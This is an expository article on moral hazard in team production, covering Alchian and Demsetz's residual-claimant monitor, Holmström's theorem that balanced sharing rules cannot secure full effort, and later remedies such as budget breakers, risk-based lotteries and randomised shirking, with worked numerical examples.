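# Moral hazard in team production: hidden effort, monitoring and trust in delegation

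## What team production and hidden effort are

Moral hazard in team production is a problem in the economics of organisation that arises when several people make one output together, each chooses how hard to work, and nobody can tell from the output who did what. Each person bears the full burden of his own effort but receives only part of what it produces, so each has a reason to do less than would be best for the group. *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, 1972) gives the standard illustration, in which two men lift heavy cargo into a truck. Anyone can weigh the load, but the weight does not show how much of the lifting either man did.

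Alchian and Demsetz define team production as production that uses several kinds of resource and whose product is not a sum of separate outputs, one from each resource. If *Z* is the output and *X*₁ and *X*₂ are two workers' inputs, the extra output from a little more *X*₁ depends on how much *X*₂ there is (∂²*Z*/∂*X*₁∂*X*₂ ≠ 0), so *Z* cannot be divided into one worker's part plus the other's. They add the condition that the resources do not all belong to one person, which turns this fact about technology into an incentive problem. Team production can still be worthwhile, because two people together can shift a crate that neither could move alone. It makes sense when the extra output more than covers the cost of keeping the team in order.

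In much cooperation, each person's contribution can be judged separately. Alchian and Demsetz ask why a cabinetmaker might work inside a lumber mill in some cases and buy his wood from a lumberman in others. When he buys the wood, he can inspect it, and it has its own price. Contributions can also be separable when people divide the work within one firm. Rauh (2017) contrasts pin-making with restaurants. If the pins come out blunt, the employer knows which worker failed, but a bad evening at a restaurant may be the fault of the food or the service. *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?*, a recent survey by Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux (2024), makes a similar distinction. An employer can pay salespeople according to what each has sold, but the results produced by furniture movers and large research groups are much harder to divide by person.

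### Why shirking pays

Invented figures for the cargo job show how the problem arises. Each man can lift hard, which brings tiredness and strain equivalent to a loss of 25, or take it easy, which brings none. The men split the value of the load equally.

| | Both lift hard | One lifts hard | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the load | 120 | 80 | 60 |
| Total cost of effort | 50 | 25 | 0 |
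| Value minus cost | 70 | 55 | 60 |
| Net gain of a man who lifts hard | 35 | 15 | – |
| Net gain of a man who takes it easy | – | 40 | 30 |

If the first man lifts hard, the second can save himself 25 by slacking. That shrinks the load by 40, but his own half shrinks by only 20, so he gains 5 and his partner loses 20. If the first man slacks, lifting hard would bring the second man only 10, less than the 25 he saves by slacking. Each man does better by slacking whatever his partner does, so they end up with 30 each, when they could have had 35 each if both had lifted hard.

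The first best is the set of efforts that would maximise output minus the total cost of effort if somebody could see effort and order it. In this example, both men lift hard and the surplus is 70. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which nobody gains by changing only his own, which here means both men slack.

The equal split is an example of a sharing rule, which sets each member's pay as a function of the team's output. Border, in the lecture notes *Moral hazard in teams* (2004), writes the pay of member *i* when output is *x* as *s*ᵢ(*x*) and allows it to be negative, which amounts to a fine. The rule satisfies budget balance if the members' pay always adds up to the output, that is, if Σ*s*ᵢ(*x*) = *x* for every *x*. The men must therefore divide even a poor day's load in full, so they cannot agree to throw part of it away as a punishment for slacking. Bengt Holmström proved in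 *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that, under his assumptions, no sharing rule with budget balance makes the first best a Nash equilibrium.

Those assumptions do not include Alchian and Demsetz's condition on technology. In Border's statement of the model, output must rise with each person's effort, smoothly and without increasing returns, and the members see only the total. Two people who pick apples into one unmarked basket would qualify, even though each apple has one picker. So the wider sense of team production, which is more useful here, covers any joint output that nobody can split into individual products after the fact.

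The temptation to slack grows with the size of the team. In a crew of ten that shares its output equally, a man whose slacking reduces that output by 40 loses only 4 himself. In *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, Rasmusen and Zenger (1990) show that small teams can write more efficient incentive contracts than large ones when the employer observes only the joint output. They find this result consistent with data from the Current Population Survey, a US government household survey.

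Alchian and Demsetz argued that competition for places on the crew is not enough to prevent slacking. An outsider could offer to do a slacker's job better for the same money, but he does not know which member is slacking, and once he joins he has the same reason to slack as the man he replaced.

### The monitor who keeps the residual

Their solution is a specialist who monitors the team. The monitor observes how the members work, directs them, and sets their pay based on what he sees. He makes a separate contract with each member and can change who is on the team. As they point out, this raises the question of who monitors the monitor, since he can shirk too and loses nothing by it if his salary is flat.

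Alchian and Demsetz deal with this by making the monitor the residual claimant, the person who keeps whatever is left after all agreed payments. In the cargo example, suppose a third person promises each man 57 for lifting hard and keeps the remainder. Each lifter clears 32 after the cost of his effort, slightly more than the 30 he gets when both slack, and the monitor keeps 6. If the monitor stops watching and both men ease off, the load drops to 60, but he still owes 114 in wages because he has no evidence to justify withholding them. He bears the whole loss of 60, so nobody needs to watch him for slacking.

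They held that owning a classical capitalist firm consists of having this bundle of rights: to receive the residual, observe the inputs, be the common party to all the contracts, change the team's membership, and sell the whole position. On their account, the employer has no special authority over his workers. He can stop dealing with them, much as a customer can stop going to a grocer.

The argument requires monitoring to be cheap and informative. With these figures, the first best is worth only 10 more than the equilibrium, so if proper supervision costs more than 10, the two men do better without it. Alchian and Demsetz saw that this would often be so. A foreman can learn a good deal from watching dockers load a truck, but far less from watching a lawyer prepare a case. Where watching reveals little, Alchian and Demsetz expected a different kind of organisation, such as a profit-sharing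 partnership.

The monitor also may not have to be the owner. Antidismal's blog post *cheung on alchian and demsetz* (2015) asks why the team cannot hire the monitor, and retells a story from the economist Steve Cheung that McManus put in a 1975 footnote. On a fast stretch of the Yangtze, gangs of men hauled boats upstream under an overseer with a whip. An American passenger demanded an end to the beating. The captain replied that nothing could be done, since the men owned the right to pull boats there and had hired the overseer themselves. A third-hand anecdote is weak evidence about Chinese river transport, but the logic holds up. Each hauler wants the others driven hard, and will accept being driven himself in return. The haulers keep the residual, and they are well placed to notice if the overseer is slacking. This seems to me too easy a case to support hired supervision in general, because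 few supervisors do their work so visibly.

Letting the monitor keep the residual also does not ensure that he reports honestly. He keeps whatever he does not pay out, so he gains by claiming that a hard worker slacked. Fleckinger and colleagues treat this as a standard difficulty, since an employer who sets bonuses by his own judgement may mark performance down to avoid paying them.

### Principals, agents and hidden effort

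Alchian and Demsetz wrote mostly in words. The models that followed use more general terms, in which a principal hands a task to an agent, who carries it out. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), gives the examples of an employee working for a manager, a lawyer serving a client, a doctor treating a patient and a chief executive serving a board. Delegation means handing an agent a task together with some of the choices about how to do it.

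In the basic model, the agent chooses an effort *e* that the principal cannot see. The result is *x* = *x*(*e*, ε), where ε stands for luck and measurement error. The principal pays the agent *s*(*x*) and keeps *x* − *s*(*x*), and the agent bears a private cost *c*(*e*). Holmström warns against taking "effort" literally. Hidden effort is any costly input that the agent chooses and others cannot observe or prove, such as care, attention, or the second check of a calculation.

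Moral hazard is the incentive to make less effort, or a different kind of effort, because others cannot see it and the person making it bears the burden alone. The wrong kind of effort can do more damage than idleness. Holmström's example is the American bank Wells Fargo, which pressed its branches to sell more products to each customer. Some managers worked hard enough but met their targets by opening accounts that the customers knew nothing about.

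Hidden effort can cause inefficiency even with a single agent. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmström (1979) gives the example of a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine can be expected to run. The owner sees only when the machine breaks down, which depends partly on luck. Pay based on running time gives the repairman a reason to work, but it also exposes him to risk, which he dislikes. With the numbers Holmström chose, the repairman exerts half the first-best effort under the best available contract.

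Without luck, though, the single-agent problem disappears. The principal can pay a fixed wage if output reaches the first-best level and nothing if it falls short, so the agent cannot slack undetected. The problem also disappears if the agent does not mind risk, because the principal can then rent him the whole business for a fixed sum, leaving him as residual claimant. The two men at the truck still have a problem even though the table above involves no luck and neither man is averse to risk. A load worth 80 proves that somebody slacked, but not which of them did.

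### Hidden ability, and effort that colleagues can see

A light load may also mean that one of the men is weak. Hidden ability differs from hidden effort in what the parties know when they make their agreement. In Holmström's pure case of moral hazard, both sides are equally well informed when they sign, and the principal can even forecast how the agent will behave. With hidden ability, the agent already knows something about himself that the principal does not, which leads to the problem economists call adverse selection. Better incentives do little for a man who cannot lift the crate, but a trial day might have revealed his weakness.

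Real teams often face both hidden effort and private information. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) uses professional cycling as an example. Riders' fitness varies enormously over three weeks of racing, and each rider knows much more about his own condition than his teammates do. The sprinter Mark Cavendish complained that his managers had told the team to support a contender for the overall title on a day when that rider was unwell and Cavendish was strong. The loss came from riders working for the wrong man because they didn't know who was stronger that day, not from laziness.

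It also matters who cannot see the effort. In the model that Border describes, no member can observe another's effort. This is doubtful in the truck example, since a man lifting one end of a crate can feel when his partner stops lifting. The foreman may not know, and even if he does, neither he nor the worker could prove it to a court. Fleckinger and colleagues distinguish these cases because they allow different remedies. Workers who see each other's effort can put pressure on a slacker or strike bargains among themselves. When everyone can see good work but no court could verify it, a promised bonus has to depend on the parties wanting to keep dealing with each other. If nobody can see more than the team's total output, there is little information for either remedy to use.

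Trust has several competing definitions in the literature. Here it means relying on effort that one can neither verify nor enforce, and so risking a loss if the other party withholds it. This is narrower than everyday usage. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016) on the award to Holmström and Oliver Hart describes contracts as helping people to be cooperative and trusting, but under the narrow definition, a contract that completely secured the effort would make trust unnecessary.

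Some of the questions that follow can be settled by proof. Once a model states what each party wants, what each can see and which payments they can promise, one can work out whether any sharing rule reaches the first best and, if none does, which assumption would have to change. Other questions need evidence, such as whether dockers ease off when they share the proceeds, how accurately workmates judge one another, and whether a central monitor helps. Experimenters have tested the last of these in the laboratory. Holmström himself observes that firms use performance pay rather sparingly and keep most employees on fixed pay, which one would not expect from the simple effort model. The theory also assumes that effort has a cost and that whoever chooses the effort bears it. It is an open question whether this holds for AI agents, which are software systems built on trained models that use tools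 to carry out tasks over several steps. The cost may fall only on the company that pays for the computing.

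## Holmström's proof that sharing the output cannot secure full effort

The two men at the truck could only lift hard or take it easy, and they split the value of the load equally. Holmström's 1982 model allows any degree of effort and any way of dividing the output, but the team still cannot achieve the first best.

### The model and the theorem

A team has *n* ≥ 2 members, and member *i* chooses any effort *a*ᵢ ≥ 0. The efforts alone determine an output *x*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ), which everyone can see. As Border assumes, output rises smoothly with each member's effort and without increasing returns. Effort costs member *i* a private amount *v*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ), which also changes smoothly, and each further unit of effort costs at least as much as the one before.

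The members are risk neutral. Member *i*'s payoff is his pay minus his cost of effort, *s*ᵢ(*x*) − *v*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ), so an extra unit of money is worth the same to him however much he already has. Moving money between members therefore leaves the sum of their payoffs unchanged, and efficiency does not depend on how they divide the output among themselves. Border shows that an outcome is efficient exactly when the efforts maximise the surplus, *x*(*a*) − Σ*v*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ), and the members receive the whole output. He assumes that some set of efforts maximises the surplus, that the maximum surplus is positive, and that every member does some work to reach it.

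The sharing rule can take any form that satisfies budget balance, with steps, bonuses and fines of any size.

Holmström proved that under any balanced sharing rule, at least one member can gain by departing from his first-best effort when all the others supply theirs.

### What equal sharing costs

Stole (1993), in *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts*, uses a two-person team that makes the loss easy to work out. Output is the sum of the two efforts, *x* = *a*₁ + *a*₂, and an effort of *a* costs the member who makes it *a*²/2. The marginal product of effort is 1 and its marginal cost is *a*, so the first best is an effort of 1 each. Output is then 2, each member bears a cost of 0.5, and the surplus is 1.

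If the two share the output equally, an extra unit of effort adds only 0.5 to the pay of the member who makes it, so each member stops at an effort of 0.5. Output falls to 1, each bears a cost of 0.125, and the surplus is 0.75. Each member gets 0.375 instead of the 0.5 he could have had. Output halves but the surplus falls by only a quarter, because the effort the members hold back is the most tiring and so adds the least after its cost.

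The loss grows quickly with team size. With *n* members, each supplies effort of 1/*n*, and equal sharing yields (2*n* − 1)/*n*² of the first-best surplus.

| Members | Effort of each | Output | Surplus | First-best surplus | Share of it kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.83 | 1.5 | 56% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.90 | 2.5 | 36% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.95 | 5.0 | 19% |

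Output is 1 whatever the size of the team. When a tenth member joins and contributes 0.1, the other nine together reduce their contributions by 0.1.

These percentages depend on the cost function and on output being a simple sum. In this example nobody has a reason to form a team, since anyone working alone would keep all of their output and net 0.5. Real teams usually form because people produce more together than apart, so the table is a poor guide to how much a real partnership loses.

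### The proof for smooth rules

A short proof covers rules under which pay changes smoothly with output. Write *s*ᵢ′ for the fraction of an extra unit of output that goes to member *i*, and *â*ᵢ for his first-best effort. At the first best, a little more effort from member *i* must add as much to output as it costs him:

∂*x*/∂*a*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ′(*â*ᵢ)

Member *i* weighs that cost against his own pay. He will choose *â*ᵢ only if a little more effort adds as much to his pay as it costs him:

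*s*ᵢ′ · ∂*x*/∂*a*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ′(*â*ᵢ)

Both equations can hold only if *s*ᵢ′ = 1, so each member must receive the entire value of any extra output. Budget balance rules this out. The members' pay adds up to *x*, so when output rises by one unit, their total pay rises by one unit, and the fractions *s*ᵢ′ must sum to 1. If each were 1, they would sum to *n*. In *The Theory of the Firm*, Holmstrom and Tirole (1987) give the argument for two workers, where the second worker's fraction is 1 minus the first's.

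Border calls this a "fake proof". Each step is correct, but the conclusion covers only smooth rules, and a team need not use one. Sales targets, minimum standards and fines all make pay jump at some level of output. At a jump *s*ᵢ′ does not exist, so the equations above do not apply. The proof therefore does not exclude a rule that cuts pay sharply as soon as output falls short. Such a rule still has a problem, because somebody has to receive the money. If the second man pays a fine whenever output is too low, the first man collects it and so has a reason to slack.

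### The proof for every rule

The truck example illustrates the general argument. When one man slacks, the value of the load falls from 120 to 80, and he saves himself 25. Nobody can tell which man slacked, so to keep both working, each must receive at least 25 less from a load worth 80 than from one worth 120, or at least 50 less in total. But there is only 40 less to share, so no way of dividing the two loads, equal or unequal, can keep both men working.

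With only two levels of effort, different figures could have reversed the result. If lifting hard cost each man 18, the two losses would need to total only 36, and an equal split would keep both men working. But in Holmström's model, members can slack by as little as they like, and for small amounts of slacking the required losses always exceed the money available. Border sets out the general proof as follows.

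1. Let *x̂* be first-best output, and consider a small shortfall *d*. For each member there is some cut in his own effort that would reduce output to *x̂* − *d* if the others kept working fully.
2. All these cuts lead to the same output. Since pay depends only on output, member *i* receives *s*ᵢ(*x̂* − *d*) whoever slacked.
3. Full effort is an equilibrium only if no member profits from making his own cut. So for every member, the loss of pay *s*ᵢ(*x̂*) − *s*ᵢ(*x̂* − *d*) must be at least as large as the effort cost he would save.
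4. Add this up over the whole team. By budget balance the losses of pay sum to exactly *d*, so *d* must be at least as large as the *n* savings put together.
5. At the first best, the last bit of effort costs just what it produces. A cut that lowers output by *d* therefore saves the member who makes it almost *d*, and the approximation gets better as *d* shrinks. The *n* savings sum to almost *nd*, and for small *d* this is more than *d*.

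These steps hold for a sharing rule of any shape, so a rule with jumps cannot secure full effort either. In the two-person example, a member who cuts his effort from 1 to 0.9 lowers output by 0.1 and saves 0.095. To deter both members, the rule would have to cut each one's share by at least 0.095, or 0.19 in total, but the shortfall reduces the output to be shared by only 0.1. In a team of ten, the cuts would have to total at least 0.95 for the same shortfall.

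The last step also needs output to respond at a positive rate to each person's effort at the first best. Border uses the assumption that returns do not increase here. Stole's shorter version of the proof divides through by the size of one member's reduction in effort and lets that reduction shrink to zero. That leaves ∂*x*/∂*a*ᵢ ≥ *n* · ∂*x*/∂*a*ᵢ, which is impossible when ∂*x*/∂*a*ᵢ is positive and *n* is two or more.

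Larger lapses are easier to deter. A member of the pair who stops work altogether saves 0.5 and lowers output by 1, which is just enough for each member to lose 0.5. A balanced rule can therefore deter either of them from stopping work, but no balanced rule can deter them from easing off slightly.

The same adding-up also limits how well any balanced rule can do. In the example, if both members work at all, their efforts can be an equilibrium under such a rule only if they sum to no more than 1. Equal sharing produces a total of exactly 1 and divides the work evenly, which minimizes the total cost of effort. So 0.75 is the most that any balanced rule can achieve for this pair, provided neither member chooses effort at random.

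Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, shows that the theorem can also fail when members are risk-averse enough, because the threat of a random fine can then deter everyone from shirking even though the money stays within the team.

### A bonus that the whole team can lose

The proof uses budget balance only in the fourth step. If the members' pay may add up to less than the output, the first best becomes possible. In the two-person example, it is enough to pay each member 1 if output reaches 2 and nothing otherwise.

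Suppose one member supplies an effort of 1. If the other does the same, he receives 1 at a cost of 0.5 and nets 0.5. If he does any less, output misses the target and he loses the whole bonus, so his best alternative is to do nothing and net zero. Doing more would raise his cost but not his pay. Full effort by both is therefore an equilibrium, and the members receive the entire output of 2. If output were 1.9, they would receive nothing, so a shortfall of 0.1 would reduce their combined pay by 2. Under a balanced rule, the same shortfall could reduce it by only 0.1.

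Border gives a general version in which each member receives a fixed bonus somewhat larger than the cost of his first-best effort. These bonuses add up to less than first-best output, so some output goes unclaimed even when everyone works. Stole's bonuses add up to the whole output when the team meets its target.

Zero effort by both is also an equilibrium. If one member does nothing, the other can reach the target only with an effort of 2. That would cost him 2 and earn him 1, so he does nothing either. Both then get zero, so in this equilibrium the bonus leaves them worse off than equal sharing, which would have given them 0.375 each.

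Whether a member works therefore depends heavily on what he expects of the others. Someone who thinks his partner will supply either full effort or none should work only if he puts the chance of full effort at a half or more, because the bonus is worth twice as much to him as the effort of earning it. In a team of ten with a target of 10 and the same bonus, a member would need at least even odds that all nine colleagues will work, since making up for even one who didn't would take more effort than the bonus is worth. If he treats their choices as independent, he has to be about 93% confident that each of them will work.

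The members' efforts can also be unequal in equilibrium. If one member supplies 0.7, the other does best to supply 1.3, because the bonus of 1 still exceeds his cost of 0.845. In general, any two efforts that sum to 2 form an equilibrium if neither is above about 1.41. Rasmusen likewise notes that under such contracts, a member who expects a colleague to slack may either slack too or work harder to make up for it.

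The members also have to stick to the rule. Once they see an output of 1.9, both would rather abandon the agreement and share what there is, and if they foresee this, the threat does not deter them. Rasmusen explains that they need an outsider who is entitled to the output whenever it falls short and who will refuse to let them off. But the outsider gains from a shortfall, so he is tempted to cause one.

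### What the principal is for

An outsider in this position is called a budget breaker, and keeps what the members forfeit when output falls short. In the abstract of *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmström presents this as a new role for the principal and argues that it gives firms with partly separate ownership and labour an advantage over partnerships. The budget breaker needs to know only the output, so he does not have to watch anyone or find out who slacked. If the scheme works, he never collects a forfeit.

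Alchian and Demsetz gave the residual to their monitor so that he would have a reason to watch. Holmström sends it outside the team so that all the members can lose at once. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* concludes that shareholders can therefore be useful even if they do no monitoring. Holmström did not dismiss monitoring, and his 1982 paper also works out which extra information about effort is valuable.

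Holmström's theorem does not apply to a team that includes the outsider, even though everyone's pay again adds up to the output. The theorem assumes that every member does some work at the first best, and the outsider's efficient effort is zero. Stole notes that anyone whose efficient contribution is to do nothing can serve as the principal. An owner whose own hidden work affects the output could not, since he too would be tempted to slack. Alchian and Demsetz's owner does work, but by watching the others he obtains information about individual effort, which Holmström's theorem assumes nobody has.

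Holmstrom and Tirole list several objections to the owner-monitor. The people who supervise work in firms rarely keep the residual, and owners rarely monitor work themselves outside small businesses. Partnerships and cooperatives also have supervisors, so supervision cannot distinguish corporations from them. On this theory, mergers between firms in the same line of business would make sense only if monitoring were cheaper on a large scale, which Holmstrom and Tirole find implausible. Their main objection is that the theory does not explain where one firm ends and another begins, because the monitor could work for a separate company under a service contract.

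The first three objections favour Holmström's account, but the last seems to count against it too. A budget breaker could also be a separate company whose contract entitles it to the forfeits.

Holmstrom and Tirole observe that partnerships and cooperatives are not very common, and take this as some support for Alchian and Demsetz, since free-riding could be a serious problem in such organisations. Holmström's theory also predicts that they would be uncommon, so this evidence does little to distinguish the two accounts. They differ more clearly about work that is hard to supervise. Alchian and Demsetz expected profit-sharing partnerships there, but on Holmström's theory a budget breaker would still have an advantage, as long as the output was clear enough to base pay on.

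### When luck affects the output

The group bonus works because full effort is certain to reach the target. Suppose that output in the example is *x* = *a*₁ + *a*₂ + ε, where ε is luck, normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5. Even if both members work fully, output now falls below 2 half the time. The bonus of 1 is then worth 0.5 on average, which only just covers the cost of the effort. According to VoxEU, the harsh penalty will not work when output is uncertain, and teams may have to be smaller than would otherwise be efficient.

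That is true of a penalty set at the first-best output. But Holmström extended the model to uncertain output and showed that other group penalties can come close to the first best. This result builds on one by the economist James Mirrlees about a single agent, which Holmström recounts in his Nobel lecture.

The easiest case is when bad luck has a limit. In Holmström's example, luck adds anything between 0 and 1 to output, with every amount equally likely, so an output below the first-best effort proves that the agent slacked. The same reasoning works for the pair if an outsider pays them fixed wages and fines each of them 1 whenever output is below 2. A member who eases off by 0.1 while the other works fully saves 0.095 but has a one-in-ten chance of being fined, an expected loss of 0.1, so he does better to work. If both work fully, neither ever pays the fine.

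If luck is normally distributed, any output, however low, might be the result of bad luck. Mirrlees's solution was to punish only extremely low outputs, but extremely harshly. The lower the output, the more likely slacking is as an explanation relative to bad luck alone, so a fine for only the worst outputs rarely falls on someone who worked. Stole's version of the theorem assumes that punishments can be arbitrarily large. It holds even if the agent is risk-averse, because the harm he expects from undeserved punishment approaches zero as the threshold for punishment falls.

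Suppose the pair share the output equally and each member also pays a fine *k* to an outsider if output falls below some threshold. Extra effort brings a member half of what it adds to output and makes the fine less likely. Full effort requires these two gains to add up to 1. If *f* is the probability density of output at the threshold when both work fully, then ½ + *kf* = 1, so *k* = 1/(2*f*).

| Threshold | Chance of the fine at full effort | Fine for each member | Average amount each pays |
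|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 16% | 1.03 | 0.16 |
| 1.0 | 2.3% | 4.6 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.13% | 56 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0.003% | 1,868 | 0.06 |

Full effort is an equilibrium in every row. Zero effort by both members is not an equilibrium, because each still keeps half of anything he adds. As the threshold falls, the fine grows but its probability falls faster, so the average payment shrinks towards zero and the members keep nearly the whole surplus of 1. But cutting the average payment from 0.16 to 0.06 requires raising the fine about 1,800-fold. A wealthy outsider could avoid the largest fines by paying the members in advance what he expects to collect.

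How well this works depends on how luck is distributed. The average payment is *F*/(2*f*), where *F* is the chance of the fine, so it approaches zero only if *F* becomes small relative to *f* as the threshold falls. This happens with the normal distribution. If the probability of very bad luck declines exponentially instead, the ratio stays constant and lowering the threshold does not reduce the average payment.

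Holmström calls Mirrlees's scheme extremely unrealistic, partly because it assumes the agent chooses his effort once, without seeing how things are going. A salesperson with a monthly target, however, can see her progress. If she has already met the target, or has no hope of meeting it, she may hold back sales to get a head start on the next month.

The members' limited wealth is a more basic obstacle. Each member of the pair earns 1 on average, and even the second row of the table requires a fine of 4.6. Rasmusen (2005), in *Further Topics in Moral Hazard*, calls this the bankruptcy constraint, since a principal cannot take more from an agent than the agent owns. In his example, the cheapest way for a company to motivate an executive would be to pay him 55 after a good result and charge him 345 after a bad one. The executive has no money, so the company instead pays him 25 for a good result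 and nothing for a bad one. This leaves him with 12.5 on average after the cost of his effort, when 5 would have been enough to hire him.

A team is less able to replace fines with rewards if all the rewards must come out of its own output. When members have no savings to lose, the strongest incentive such a team can give at full effort is to pay out everything if output is above its expected level and nothing if it is below. For the pair, this makes an extra unit of effort worth about 1.05 to the member supplying it, just more than the 1 it costs him. The pair could therefore be kept at full effort, but they would still go unpaid about half the time. In a team of ten, the extra unit would be worth only about 0.85, even if luck moved total output no more than it does for two, so no rule based on output alone could keep all ten at full effort.

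## Ways round the proof and what each one costs

A team can avoid the result of Holmström's theorem by dropping one of its assumptions: that all the money stays inside the team, that members do not mind risk, that nobody randomises their effort, or that a shortfall never shows who slacked. Members who work together repeatedly can also avoid it, because they can punish one another later. Most of these methods need either very large penalties or somebody who profits when the team fails.

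### The outsider's temptation

Under the group bonus, each member of the two-person team receives 1 if output reaches 2, and an outsider keeps all the output if it falls short. The outsider earns nothing when both members work, but he can profit by secretly paying one of them 0.6 to stay idle. The other member still supplies an effort of 1, so output is 1, and the outsider owes no bonus and keeps 0.4 after the bribe. The idle member gets 0.6 instead of the 0.5 he would have netted by working, while his colleague receives nothing for his effort.

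The outsider does better still by asking for a smaller cut in effort. If he pays 1 to a member who eases off only to 0.95, output is 1.95 and the outsider nets 0.95. Mukesh Eswaran and Ashok Kotwal raised this objection in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking* (1984). 鵜野 (2024), in *階層組織の失敗*, a Japanese review of the debate, describes their bribe as slightly more than the member's bonus, paid in return for an output just below the target. The outsider profits because he no longer owes the other members their bonuses. He would still be tempted if he could keep part of the output when the team succeeds. If each bonus only just covered the 0.5 cost of effort, he would keep 1 from a successful team, but he could keep almost 1.5 by paying one member a bribe of 0.5 for a tiny shortfall.

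The same problem arises in schemes other than the group bonus. In Holmström's proof, deterring every member from a small shortfall *d* requires losses of pay that total almost *nd*. Output falls by only *d*, so somebody outside the team must gain about (*n* − 1)*d*, unless the members destroy the money. Bringing in a second outsider to discipline the first creates the same problem with the second. Even if no bribe is paid, a member who suspects that the outsider has paid a colleague to stay idle has no reason to work.

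Martin Gaynor replied in 1989 that the members can protect themselves against an outsider who bribes one of them to slack. In a model without luck, output falls short only if somebody slacks, so members who see a shortfall can infer a bribe and dismiss the outsider. Gaynor also suggested that the forfeited output could go to charity. Competition for the outsider's position would help too, because rivals would offer to hold it for nothing. If only the outsider can see the output, the members can pay him a fixed fee so that he gains nothing from a shortfall.

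Thomas Hammond and Gary Miller disputed nearly all of this in 1992. According to 鵜野, they made these points:

- Members who can dismiss the outsider can also take back what they forfeited, so the threat no longer deters anyone.
- Once luck affects output, a shortfall does not prove that anybody took a bribe.
- A charity that receives the forfeits has the same reason to bribe a member as the outsider had.
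- An outsider on a fixed fee has little reason to set the target carefully or check whether the team has met it.
- Concern for his reputation will not restrain an outsider in his last year of work. The members foresee this and dismiss him a year earlier, which makes that year his last, and the reasoning runs back to the start of his career.

They also doubted that workers can always see the output. In 1988 the chemical company Du Pont tied pay in its fibres division to a profit target, and a union representative asked how the workers would know whether they had reached it. Managers can legitimately move profit from one year to the next, and a payer who also measures the output can do this without a secret deal with a worker. Hammond and Miller's argument seems stronger to me, because even if a fixed fee stops the outsider from bribing anyone, somebody still has to receive the forfeits.

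### Members who dislike risk

Rasmusen keeps the money inside the team and replaces the outsider with a lottery. If output falls short under his "scapegoat" contract, one randomly chosen member forfeits whatever he can afford to lose, and the others share that money and the output. If it falls short under his "massacre" contract, everyone forfeits except one randomly chosen member, who receives the forfeited money and the output. Pay adds up to output under both contracts, but for members who dislike risk, the draw is worse than its average payment suggests.

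With two members the contracts are identical. In the simplest version, the pair toss a coin for the whole output whenever it falls below 2. This does not deter a member who is indifferent to risk. If he cuts his effort to 0.5, he expects to receive half of 1.5, and his effort costs him 0.125, so he nets 0.625 instead of 0.5. A member who dislikes risk may prefer to keep up his effort and receive 1 for certain.

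How risk-averse the members must be for this to work depends on how much they can stake. Rasmusen assumes that a person's attitude to a given gamble does not change with his wealth. If utility is also scaled to keep the efficient effort at 1 each, the coin toss alone deters a member who would give up about 0.2 to avoid tossing a coin to win or lose 1. If he would give up only 0.1, the loser must also pay the winner about 0.3 from his savings, and if he would give up only 0.025, about 1.5. For a risk-neutral pair, no stake is large enough, because raising it leaves the average payment unchanged.

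Rasmusen proves that the scapegoat contract secures full effort if the penalties or the members' risk aversion are large enough, and that the massacre contract works whenever any balanced contract does. Suppose each member of a team of ten has savings of 1, and somebody shirks very slightly, so that output is just under 10. The scapegoat contract takes one member's savings and gives each of the other nine about 1.22, more than the 1 they would have earned if nobody had shirked. The massacre contract takes nine members' savings and gives the tenth almost 19. The average payoff is about 1 under both contracts, but the massacre contract is far riskier. On the same assumptions about utility, the scapegoat contract deters shirking only if members would pay about 0.42 to avoid the coin toss for 1, while the massacre contract deters it if they would pay 0.014.

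Nobody outside the team gains from failure here, so no outsider has a reason to bribe a member. The members may still renegotiate, because they would all rather call off the draw and divide the output. To prevent this, Rasmusen proposes drawing lots after the members have chosen their efforts but before they see the output. Anyone who objects must have shirked, since the draw is harmless if everybody worked. Once the members know who will lose, those who stand to win will block any change. A team with a rough impression of who shirked could also use it to choose the loser instead of drawing at random, and frequent mistakes would not weaken the deterrent.

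All this assumes that luck does not affect output. If a broken machine could cause a shortfall, members who had worked hard would sometimes have to face the draw. The threat works because members dislike risk, so the contract would then be a burden even to those who worked hard.

### Occasional deliberate shirking

A team of risk-neutral members can come close to full efficiency without an outsider if one of them sometimes shirks on purpose. Legros and Matthews (1993) proved this for a large class of partnerships, including those with the smooth output and effort costs that Holmström assumed. Because of the deliberate shirking, some output levels become evidence that another member has shirked too.

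In the two-person example, suppose member 1 supplies an effort of 1 with probability 99% and does nothing with probability 1%, while member 2 always supplies 1. Output is then usually 2 and occasionally 1. Output below 1 proves that member 2 slacked, because member 2's full effort would have produced 1 even if member 1 did nothing. The contract can therefore make member 2 pay member 1 a fine whenever output is below 1.

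1. Member 1 must be willing both to work and to idle. He receives 0.5 if output is 1 and 1 if output is 2, so the increase exactly covers his effort cost of 0.5. For an output *x* in between, he receives 0.5 + (*x* − 1)²/2, which again just covers his cost. Member 2 gets the rest.
2. Member 2 nets 0.495 on average if he works fully. His most tempting alternative is to halve his effort. In 99 cases out of 100, output is then 1.5 and his share is 0.875. Counting nothing yet for the hundredth case, he expects 0.741 after an effort cost of 0.125.
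3. The fine must therefore cost him at least 0.246 on average. He would pay it only one time in a hundred, so it must be about 24.6.

The fine is more than twelve times the team's total output. If both members follow their assigned roles, nobody pays it, and the team loses only half a per cent of the first-best surplus. More frequent idling allows a smaller fine.

| Chance that member 1 idles | Expected surplus | Fine for member 2 |
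|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 18% | 0.91 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 0.995 | 24.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.9995 | 250 |

The arrangements in the middle rows look more practical than aiming for a near-perfect result. If member 2 has savings of 1, as much as he normally earns from the job, the pair can reach a surplus of 0.91, whereas no balanced rule without randomisation could give them more than 0.75.

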